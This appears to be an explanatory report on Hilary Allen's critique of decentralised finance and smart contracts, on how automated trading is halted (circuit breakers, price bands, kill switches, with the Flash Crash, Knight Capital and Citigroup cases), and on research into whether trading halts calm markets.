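*DeFi* compares decentralised finance with shadow banking, meaning services that work like banking but escape bank regulation. Allen expects decentralised finance to repeat three of shadow banking's weaknesses: heavy borrowing, rigidity and runs.

Heavy borrowing and rigid contracts make each other more dangerous. Anyone who can program can create new tokens, and no law limits how much people may borrow against them. Borrowers can also pledge the tokens they have borrowed as collateral for another loan. A typical DeFi loan sells the collateral automatically if its value falls too far. If a borrower pledges $150 of tokens for a $100 loan and the contract sells them when their value falls to $120, the borrower has no lender to ask for more time. Borrowers may have to sell other assets to prevent the automatic sale, which pushes down the prices of those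 assets too.

Whoever controls the program could suspend these sales. That might be its creators or the holders of governance tokens, which carry votes on how the program works. Allen thinks it very unlikely that anyone could find these people and get them to agree before the contract executes. Undoing the sales afterwards would require agreement among the blockchain's operators, who took more than a month to respond to a large theft on Ethereum in 2016.

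Her account of who runs DeFi complicates this argument. In the same article she calls decentralisation largely unrealistic. Founders may keep control, a few large investors often hold most of the votes, and almost all users reach the blockchain through two companies. Allen's objection must therefore be that the people who could step in are slow, sometimes anonymous, and under little pressure to protect anyone outside DeFi. She adds that even well-meaning ones would know too little about the rest of the financial system to judge the effects of their decisions. This is a weaker claim than that nobody can intervene, but a regulator trying to stop a fire sale within the hour would face much the same problem in either case.

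Allen writes that authorities may need to release the largest firms from margin calls and loan repayments, because their failure could bring down other firms. Under such a policy, a small borrower would still lose her collateral on schedule. Pistor objected to the same unequal treatment in ordinary finance, and the power to pause automated contracts would not end it.

### Can programmers write exceptions?

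The smart coco could guard against a single faulty number by comparing the bank's figure with a second source and converting only if the two agreed. Allen accepts this but thinks the cost will discourage it. The Ethereum blockchain charges a fee, known as gas, for every computation, and consulting another oracle adds to the fee. She expects users to pay for protection against ordinary problems but not against disasters that may never happen. Gas also becomes more expensive when the network is busy, as it would be in a panic.

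A second oracle protects only against errors that somebody expected. To cover an unforeseen event, programmers would have to let a person stop the contract for reasons they could not list in advance. Investors would then have to trust that person, and they would lose some of the certainty that made self-execution attractive. This seems a bigger obstacle than cost, since a bond worth millions of dollars could easily pay for a second oracle, and checking a simple on-off switch costs very little. Allen's argument is strongest on unforeseen events, because her opponents can answer it only by bringing back human discretion.

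### Allen's remedies

In 2020 Allen proposed that regulators approve new financial algorithms before firms use them, and require certain safeguards. Each smart contract would need a mechanism that lets a regulator or an independent arbitrator pause it in an emergency. She calls this a circuit breaker, although someone would have to decide to use it, unlike the automatic circuit breakers on exchanges.

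A pause would come too late if the smart coco converted the instant it received the wrong figure. The code would also have to wait, perhaps for a day, between the trigger and the conversion. That would give the bank time to discover that $120 billion should have been $100 billion. But if the figure was right, other creditors would have a day to pull their money out before the new equity arrived. The best delay also depends on the contract, because a volatile token used as collateral for a loan could lose most of its value in a day.

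Allen also suggests allowing smart assets only on ledgers where a central authority chooses the operators. The bank would then know whom to ask to reverse a mistaken conversion, and traders would be less uncertain about who could reverse it. This would give up the independence from central control that draws many people to blockchains, but ordinary bonds don't need that independence.

Regulators could check these safeguards without reading the source code, by running a program in test mode and seeing whether the pause worked. Reading code is a poor way to predict what a program will do. Allen quotes an estimate by the writer Samuel Arbesman that even 1,000 lines can contain more than a trillion trillion possible paths.

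For programs that learn from data, Allen proposes war games that test firms' algorithms together in simulated crises. The exercises would let regulators see how the programs interact and would train the programs on rare events. Using the same scenarios for every program could make them behave more alike, so regulators would need to keep changing the scenarios.

Many token developers don't work for a firm that any financial regulator supervises. Allen would influence them indirectly, by requiring banks to hold more capital against smart assets that lacked the safeguards. Developers who wanted banks as customers would then have a reason to include the safeguards.

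By 2023, Allen's focus had shifted to keeping DeFi small. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, had found that DeFi mostly served its own users and posed little threat to the wider economy for the time being. Allen wanted to keep it that way. She proposed barring banks from running DeFi programs, investing in crypto, accepting it as collateral, or issuing stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. She feared that regulating DeFi like banking would make it look safe and help it grow.

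She also suggested licensing DeFi programs and stablecoins. Applicants would have to show that their product had a purpose connected to growth in the real economy, that they could manage the risks, and that it was unlikely to harm financial stability or monetary policy. Allen thought most existing DeFi programs and stablecoins would struggle to meet these requirements.

### Who has to prove what?

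These proposals put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology. Allen calls her approach precautionary, meaning that policy should lean towards preventing serious harm even when nobody knows how likely it is. She doesn't require proof that a product is safe, which she thinks is impossible. But she presumes that the benefits of precaution exceed its costs, even if nobody can measure those benefits. In a passage from the book reproduced in Life Itself's *Driverless Finance Notes*, she accepts that such decisions will depend partly on "assumptions and value judgments".

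Allen argues that regulators should act early because they lose influence as a technology spreads. A working system is harder to change than a design, and an established industry can lobby against new rules. By the time a crisis reveals the danger, the public has already been harmed.

Vern McKinley disputes this approach in the Cato Institute's *Could Fintech Crash Economy*, a review of Allen's 2022 book. He complains that she describes what "might" or "could" happen without estimating how likely it is. One of her examples is a run on Venmo, a payment app whose balances lack deposit insurance. McKinley would tell customers plainly that their money is uninsured and let them take the risk. That respects their choice, but it doesn't answer Allen's concern about bystanders, who never agreed to take that risk.

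McKinley's complaint about probabilities is harder to answer. He quotes Allen as writing that regulation is worth pursuing if it can be "even partially successful" in preventing or mitigating crises. Taken literally, that would justify regulation at almost any cost. Precaution can deprive people of cheaper loans and investment advice, and Allen acknowledges that her 2020 article does not weigh benefits and costs even-handedly, because others had already praised the benefits at length. She argues that governments have other ways to help people who lack financial services. That may be true, but those people lose out if governments don't use them.

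McKinley also doubts that officials would do better than markets. He writes that regulators failed to supervise the largest banks properly before 2007 and did not expect the crisis to be so large. Allen's book gives a large role to the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury agency that McKinley says accomplished little in its first ten years on about $75 million a year. Allen concedes that people have a poor record of judging financial risk, and she suggests that well-designed automation could make finance more resilient.

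This record is a stronger argument against prior approval than against a power to pause. An official who approves a new product has to predict how it will behave in a future crisis, while one who pauses a contract can see that something has already gone wrong, though she may still misjudge what to do about it. Prior approval is easier to defend when it only requires features such as a pause and a named operator, because the regulator doesn't have to predict which event will make them necessary.

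### Allen's position in 2025 and 2026

Allen has since become more sceptical of the technology itself. In *Fintech and the False Promise of Techno-Solutionism*, Allen (2024) urged regulators to ask whether new technology could solve the problems its promoters said it would. Allen (2025) developed the argument in the *Southern California Law Review*. In a February 2026 interview, published by Ritholtz as *Transcript*, she said that early in her career she had generally believed claims that financial technology was revolutionary and efficient. She now thinks much of the industry succeeds by avoiding regulation.

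She was less critical of smart contracts themselves, which she said have "pros and cons" and can run on an ordinary database. She objected more strongly to running them on public blockchains. A few individuals maintain Bitcoin's software, she said, and the Ethereum Foundation maintains Ethereum's. None of them has a legal duty to invest in security or to get the system working again after a failure. This danger is additional to the one in her earlier work. If the ledger behind a smart coco broke down, nobody would have to repair it, and holders might be unable to sell the bond or collect their interest.

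Allen also said in the interview that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, had become as accurate as they would ever be. Later models have been more accurate, but her case against self-execution doesn't depend on that prediction. Even a perfectly programmed smart coco would convert on a false figure if its terms required it and nobody could stop it.

She ended by warning that the financial system was "on the brink of a crisis", because there were warning signs while the government was dismantling regulation. She would not say when the crisis would come.

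## How is automated trading halted, and who decides?

Most halts on stock exchanges are automatic, unlike the emergency pause that Hilary Allen wants for smart contracts. They are triggered at thresholds that people chose months or years earlier. Brokers and trading firms have their own controls, which stop one firm's orders without halting trading for everyone else.

### Circuit breakers for the whole market

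American exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell almost 23 percent in one day, as Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* recounts. The early thresholds were set in points, so they became smaller percentages as the index rose. By October 1997, a fall of about 7 percent was enough to close the market early. The SEC approved looser limits the next year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading*, a 10 percent fall would generally halt trading for an hour, a 20 percent fall for two hours and a 30 percent fall for the rest of the day.

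Today's circuit breakers trip sooner, but the first two halts are much shorter. They measure how far the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, has fallen from the previous day's close. The SEC's investor guide, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, gives three thresholds. If the previous close was 6,000, they would work as follows.

| Fall in the index | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
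|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

A market-wide halt automatically stops trading on every American stock exchange at once. The SEC can also, at its discretion, suspend trading in one company's shares for up to ten business days or, if the president does not disapprove, all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days.

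### Price bands for a single share

A faulty program can distort the price of one share without moving a market index much. After the flash crash of May 2010, American exchanges therefore designed a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents trades outside a band around each share's recent price. The band is centered on a reference price, roughly the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It extends 5 percent in each direction for shares above $3 in the S&P 500 or the broader Russell 1000, and 10 percent for most other shares above $3. Cheaper shares have wider bands.

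Suppose shares in an S&P 500 company have traded at an average of $50.00, which sets a lower limit of $47.50 and an upper limit of $52.50. At 11:00:00, a faulty program sends so many sell orders that the lowest asking price drops to $47.50. Shares can still trade at that price, but not below it. If buyers take everything on offer at $47.50 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, trading continues. Otherwise, at 11:00:15, the exchange that lists the share must declare a five-minute pause. Trading resumes at about 11:05:15 with an auction, in which the exchange gathers orders and finds the single price that matches as many as possible.

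If the best buyer offers $47, which is outside the band, and the cheapest seller asks $48, the two sides can't trade, but the 15-second countdown doesn't start. The listing exchange may then declare a pause if it thinks one would help.

Because the reference price follows recent trades, the bands catch sudden moves but not gradual ones. If the same share fell by 50 cents a minute, its five-minute average would be only about $1.25 above the current price, so it could fall from $50 to $40 in 20 minutes without a pause. That may be sensible if the company has announced terrible results, but the bands would do just as little to stop a program that was selling steadily by mistake. The exchanges' own review, the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, found no need to recalibrate the daytime bands.

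### Volatility auctions in Europe

European exchanges often switch a share from continuous trading to an auction when its price moves too far. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Euronext, which runs the Paris exchange. Euronext sets a "collar", a percentage range around a reference price. If an order would trade outside the collar, the system either fills only the part that fits inside it or puts the share in "reservation mode", which halts trading until after an auction. Each exchange sets its own auction length, usually a few minutes. The trigger is automatic, as in the United States, but traders can use the auction to reconsider their orders.

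Bellia and colleagues studied 2013 order records for 37 large French shares and identified periods when a price fell sharply. None of those falls triggered a Euronext safeguard. Euronext could catch more of them with a narrower price collar, but that would also stop orderly trading more often.

### Limits and kill switches inside firms

A broker can block a mistaken order before it reaches an exchange. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, its market access rule, in November 2010. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also block orders with an implausible price or size and orders that look like duplicates.

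The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. A blocked order goes no further unless someone corrects it or raises the limit.

A 2017 European Union regulation explicitly requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which must let them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. Firms must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for it, so they can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. Someone at the firm decides when to use the switch and when to resume trading, and the regulation does not specify a loss or price move that must trigger it. Compliance staff must be able to use the switch themselves or contact someone who can.

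### Five seconds in May 2010

The most famous automatic halt, during the Flash Crash, lasted five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reproduces much of the official account by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets.

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. The company set a program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

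By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price had fallen 5.1 percent in those 13 minutes. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini.

The safeguard, called Stop Logic, is meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange would not execute any (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and rose 6.4 percent in the 23 minutes after the halt began.

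CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery, saying it let traders supply the buy orders that the market lacked. CME was praising its own safeguard, and one episode can't show what would have happened without it. But the timing fits CME's account, and Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a government advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event.

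Five seconds was too short for anyone to find out why the price was falling. According to the official report, the mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., after the recovery had begun. If the pause helped, it probably gave buy orders time to build up, and many of those orders would have come from other programs.

The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling after 2:45. Firms that normally stood ready to buy had programs that automatically paused trading when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could assess the risk. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but so many did it that few buyers were left. Some sell orders met only stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as a penny that nobody expected to trade at. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60 percent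 away from those at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled many of these trades. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

Market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger that day because their first threshold was still a 10 percent decline, and the Dow's worst loss was a little over 9 percent.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because it could not stop its computers. The SEC traced the malfunction to a software update for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange.

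A technician had to copy new code to eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. The technician missed one, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that used to activate it. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step elsewhere without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

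At about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system began sending staff emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the eighth server took 212 customer orders and repeatedly sent out smaller orders to fill them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. It bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. For 37 of the companies, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in the shares while the price moved by more than 10 percent.

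Senior staff at Knight noticed at the opening that shares were piling up in an internal account with a $2 million limit. The firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit could have stopped the trading almost at once. But Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The firm's main monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits and gave delayed, inaccurate figures when trading was heavy.

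Staff then tried to find the fault while the server kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which made the problem worse because more orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's technology staff could have stopped the losses without diagnosing the fault. Disconnecting the servers would have ended the unwanted trading, though it would also have delayed some customers' orders. Knight had no written procedure for this, and the SEC concluded that the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight later asked for its trades to be cancelled, but it had to accept most of them. It also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

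### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Unlike Knight, which had no automatic limit, Citigroup's London trading business had several in May 2022, and they stopped most of a far larger mistake. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) investigated, and its *Final Notice* (2024) gives an almost minute-by-minute account.

On the morning of 2 May, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of as the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

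The trader checked the total, but a price feed was down, so the system had replaced the unit price with minus 1. The box the trader looked at therefore showed minus 58,000,000, the figure expected for a sale. Other boxes on the same screen showed the true value. The trader's mistake resembles the automation bias that Allen describes.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, but most came from soft blocks, which the trader overrode without reading the full list. Another window showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A selling algorithm then began dividing the orders into small pieces to sell over the day.

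The $444 billion ended up as follows.

| What happened | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped it before it reached the algorithm | $248 billion |
| The algorithm's system rejected it | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it during selling | $163 billion |
| It was still for sale when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Buyers bought it | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94 percent of the order, but Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

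The staff who monitored for such errors didn't catch this one. The usual monitoring desk had handed over to another desk at 08:48, minutes before the mistake, because of staff leave. The second desk normally watched clients' orders, not Citigroup's own. It received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds, but nobody passed them on. As the market fell, its staff telephoned other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. A third team, whose system filtered out all but eight of the alerts, emailed about the problem at 09:31.

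By then the trader had already cancelled the order. At 09:07 the trader checked a risk report, expecting it to show that Citigroup would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed a fast-growing $800 million bet that shares would fall. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 09:10:30.

A hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank had never extended it to London. Another control suspended sales of any share whose price had moved 15 percent. The threshold had been 5 percent until March 2020, when Citigroup raised it because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed the higher figure in the next two years. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises Britain's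 banks, separately fined it £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

### When should a person step in?

Hard limits have a clear advantage over people when a firm's own system is at fault, because the damage grows every second and a limit can block the next order before anyone knows what has gone wrong. Staff at both Knight and Citigroup saw that something was wrong but spent minutes looking for the cause. A standing instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would suit such cases better, even if it sometimes stopped a system that was working properly.

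The same instruction could do harm if the trouble lies elsewhere in the market. In 2010, many firms that had sent no mistaken orders paused their programs in reaction to strange prices, which left fewer buyers for everyone else. Judgment is more useful in that position, because a person who works out that prices are falling for no good reason may decide to keep buying. It is also harder to exercise, because firms in the middle of a crash often can't tell whether the trouble comes from their own orders or from elsewhere in the market.

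People also have to choose the limits and keep them up to date. Citigroup had a plausible reason to loosen its price control in March 2020, but it mistakenly left the control loose after markets calmed. Warnings need similar care, because a trader who sees hundreds of them at once, most about ordinary orders, has little chance of spotting the one that matters.

### Trading through the night

Longer trading hours make it harder to have the right people present. On the evening of Sunday, 6 December 2026, Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange's Arca platform and other American exchanges began trading overnight. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026), the exchanges open at 9 p.m. Eastern time and close at 8 p.m. the next day for an hour of maintenance. They still close at weekends and on holidays.

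Nasdaq was previously open 16 hours a day. According to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026), the longer day is meant to serve investors in other time zones and compete with platforms that trade digital assets around the clock. The SEC had approved similar plans from a new exchange, 24X, in November 2024 and from NYSE Arca in February 2025. Some brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8 percent of all trading from April to June 2026. When so few people are trading, even a modest mistaken order can move a price sharply.

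The exchanges have introduced temporary price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., as described in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). For most shares, the exchange compares the official closing price with the last sale price as of 7:45 p.m. It sets the lower limit 20 percent below the lower price and the upper limit 20 percent above the higher one. If a share closed at $50 and last sold for $48, it could trade between $38.40 and $60 all night.

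During the overnight session, trading does not pause automatically when a share's price reaches the limit of its price band. The listing exchange may halt the share at its discretion, for example if orders keep arriving outside the band. The share then cannot trade again until the overnight session ends, when the SEC expects more buyers and sellers to be available. Overnight trading therefore relies more on human judgment than daytime trading does, although fewer people are working at that hour.

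The market-wide circuit breakers don't operate overnight either. Neither the daytime nor the overnight price bands apply from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. or from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m., so brokers' own checks are especially important during those hours. The exchanges set the overnight bands to end at 4 a.m. so that prices could respond freely to company news, which often comes out before the main session.

A large firm can have staff abroad watch its programs overnight, since 3 a.m. in New York is 8 a.m. in London and 5 p.m. in Tokyo. This requires more handovers like the one at Citigroup, where the replacement desk was at work and receiving alerts but did not recognise the bank's own order. The staff taking over need to know which programs are running and have the authority to shut them down without waking someone in New York.

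## Do trading halts calm markets?

Exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, hoping that a pause would calm frightened investors. Economists have disagreed ever since about whether it does. The best evidence that it does comes from short pauses in individual shares in Tokyo. The best-known failure is China's market-wide circuit breaker, which regulators withdrew in January 2016 after four trading days.

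### Two predictions

A fast fall in prices keeps buyers away. Someone who thinks a share is cheap at $45 can't tell what price her order will get, or whether the sellers know something she doesn't. She waits, and without her order the price drops further. A halt gives her time to check the news, and if trading resumes with an auction, she can state her price alongside many other buyers. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, trace this case for halts to the presidential commission that investigated the 1987 crash and to the economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein.

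The opposite prediction, known as the magnet effect, is that an approaching halt speeds up the price move that triggers it. An investor who needs cash by the evening might normally sell half her shares in the morning and half in the afternoon to avoid pushing the price down. If a halt seems close, she may sell everything at once because she might not be able to trade in the afternoon. If many investors do this, their selling causes the halt they feared. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam formalized the argument in 1994. Investors in money market funds have had a similar reason to hurry when they expected a fund to restrict withdrawals.

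Both predictions can be true of the same halt, since one mainly concerns what happens during the halt and the other what happens before it. According to Sifat and Mohamad, tests of the magnet effect have given inconsistent results, partly because market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers have had to study single shares or futures.

### Why prices might rush towards a halt

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled how borrowing produces the magnet effect. Two groups of investors trade a stock, and whichever group is more optimistic at the time borrows from the other to buy more. While the market is open, the borrowers can protect themselves by selling a little each time the price falls. They can't sell during a halt, and by the time trading resumes the stock may be worth less than they owe. They therefore sell enough to repay all their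 debt before a halt begins. The only possible buyers are the pessimists, who will pay no more than they think the stock is worth.

Suppose optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists value it at $90. If the two groups are equally wealthy, the open-market price will be about $95. At the moment of a halt, the price has to be $90, because the pessimists must be willing to hold shares that the optimists can no longer finance. This $5 drop doesn't require any bad news about the company. If the optimists had nine-tenths of the wealth, the price would drop from about $99 to $90, so a halt would distort the price more when pessimists held a smaller share of the wealth.

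Investors anticipate this, so the price begins to move towards the pessimists' valuation before it reaches the threshold. A small piece of bad news then lowers the price both because the company is worth less and because the halt is closer. Chen and colleagues predict that near the threshold volatility rises drastically, trading surges, and large falls become increasingly likely compared with large rises. These changes make a halt more likely. Chen and colleagues report that market data support their predictions.

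In the model, a halt can make people better or worse off, because they trade for different reasons. An investor whose job has become less secure might sell shares to someone better able to bear the risk. Both gain from that trade, and a halt prevents it. Another investor might borrow to buy shares because he wrongly believes that they will soar, and a halt could save him from a bigger loss. Whether circuit breakers do more good than harm depends on which motive is more important. An exchange can't identify either motive from an order, so regulators can't decide from the model whether to have a circuit breaker.

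The model also assumes that a halt lasts until the end of the trading period. A borrower is much less exposed during a five-minute pause, so the magnet effect should be weaker.

### China's four days

China adopted circuit breakers after its main share index, the CSI 300, fell 45 percent in three months in 2015. From 1 January 2016, a move of 5 percent in either direction would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent would close the market for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the times of each halt. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index was down 7 percent and the market had closed. On 7 January the index fell 5 percent within 12 minutes of the opening. The fall reached 7 percent at 9:58,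 about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the circuit breakers from the next day, by which time the market had lost more than a tenth of its value.

China's thresholds were unusually close together. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) gives the South Korean ones.

| Market | First halt | Second halt | Market closes for the day | Distance from first halt to closure |
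|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | None | 7% | 2 points |
| United States | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20% | 13 points |
| South Korea | 8%, 20 minutes | 15%, 20 minutes | 20% | 12 points |

After the first halt, a Chinese investor who needed to sell that day knew that a further fall of only 2 percentage points would end trading until the next morning. In the United States, it would take a further fall of 13 points. The United States once had a narrow gap too. An early version of a paper by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) describes how exchanges halted trading at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, after a fall of about 4.5 percent. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the market had closed for the day because the fall had passed 7 percent.

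The speed of the second fall suggests a magnet effect, but panicking investors might have sold just as fast without a circuit breaker. Jian and colleagues therefore used second-by-second records of index futures to compare the four days with a period when China had no circuit breakers and the index made a move large enough to have triggered one.

As the index neared a real threshold, a sudden jump in price, usually downwards, became more likely. The next price change was no more likely to be a fall, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. In the comparison period, the distance to the imaginary threshold made no difference to the chance of a jump. Near the real thresholds, more traders wanted to trade at once, but the supply of waiting orders did not grow to match.

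This is some of the most direct evidence of a magnet effect in a whole market, though it comes from only two days of halts. Jian and colleagues say that no major economic news explains the falls, but that is doubtful for 7 January, when China's central bank set a noticeably weaker exchange rate for the yuan before the market opened.

China's many individual investors may have worsened the effects of its market-wide trading halts. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to information and contributed to volatility. They stress that individual investors dominate Chinese trading, and an individual with little information may treat a halt as a sign that something is badly wrong. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese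 stock markets* (2018) reports that trading in single Chinese shares tends to cool as the price nears its daily limit. A price limit prevents trades beyond a certain price without closing the market, so an investor can still sell at the limit if anyone is buying.

### How tight should a circuit breaker be?

Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, offer another explanation for the failure of China's circuit breaker. In their model, investors fear a future shock that would make many of them need cash at once. Some sell early to get ahead of the others, as depositors rush to withdraw in a bank run, and these sales are wasteful if the shock never comes.

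A circuit breaker can stop the early selling, but an exchange can't distinguish people who are selling out of fear from people who need the money today. The threshold should therefore be loose when many investors probably need cash now, so that they can get it. A tight threshold does more good than harm when a later shock is moderately likely, because much of the selling then probably comes from investors trying to sell before others do.

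A circuit breaker that trips after a small fall backfires when a later shock is possible but unlikely. Most investors would otherwise prefer to wait, because selling early in a falling market is expensive. The breaker limits that expense, since nobody can sell for much less than the threshold price, so more investors sell early to protect themselves against the shock. Bongaerts and colleagues think China's experience fits this case.

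They suggest basing the threshold on estimates of both probabilities, and show how to make those estimates from market data. A threshold that changed with the estimates would suit conditions better than a fixed one, but investors would find it harder to predict, and an exchange could easily get the estimates wrong in a crisis.

### Four American halts in March 2020

American exchanges halted the whole market on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 triggered each halt, and after trading resumed the index never reached the 13 percent fall that would have triggered a second. It still finished more than 7 percent down on three of the four days, and almost 12 percent down on 16 March.

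The World Federation of Exchanges, whose members run exchanges, studied trading in companies just large enough to be in the S&P 500 and others just too small. Its announcement, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, reports that after the halts, prices steadied and became more informative, and selling pressure eased. Traders also held back from aggressive orders just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

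The federation found no significant difference between companies inside and outside the index. This suggests that index funds didn't cause the market's behavior, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the halts, because every company in the sample was halted. The main comparison is between the minutes before a halt and the period after it. Markets often calm down after their most volatile minutes anyway, so some of the improvement might have happened without a halt. The federation's members also have an interest in showing that their safeguards work.

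The exchanges' own review has the same weakness. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which the SEC requested, concluded that the halts had calmed the market and that the thresholds should not change. The group consisted of representatives of the exchanges and FINRA, with industry advisers.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one set of trading data with the change in another that the event did not affect in the same way. It finds that the halts increased volatility immediately after reopening and widened the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. The halts also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, which fits supporters' prediction that halts bring in buyers. The paper concludes that the overall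 effect was stabilising.

Hui Chen, who teaches at MIT Sloan, has asked whether markets needed to pause so often during a real economic shock, according to the school. Investors in March 2020 were trying to work out what a pandemic would do to the economy, and a 15-minute pause was too short for them to find out.

### What would have happened without a pause?

Single-share pauses are common enough to study in large numbers, but they raise the same problem. A pause happens because a price is already moving sharply, so shares that have just been paused will usually be more volatile than others. Simply comparing the two groups would make pauses look harmful even if they helped. Researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what the same share would have done without the pause.

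Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, studied the single-share pauses that began on Nasdaq after the flash crash of May 2010. They used order records to compare paused shares with shares that had made similar moves before the rules existed. Traders found more accurate prices during a pause, but afterwards volatility was higher and it was harder to trade without moving the price. Traders also behaved differently beforehand because a pause was possible. Hautsch and Horvath concluded that pauses cause extra volatility instead of calming markets.

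The method assumes that similar price moves would have played out the same way in both periods. But the market was also changing in other ways, including in the amount of high-frequency trading, which could account for part of the difference.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, used a quirk in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's rules to study pauses without comparing different periods. The exchange sets its thresholds in yen instead of percentages. If the threshold is 30 yen, a share priced at 1,000 yen pauses after a 3 percent move, but one priced at 1,400 yen pauses after a move of about 2.1 percent. The second share is more likely to be paused, for a reason unrelated to the company's news. This allowed them to use the distance to the threshold to separate the effect of the pause from the effect of whatever had moved the price.

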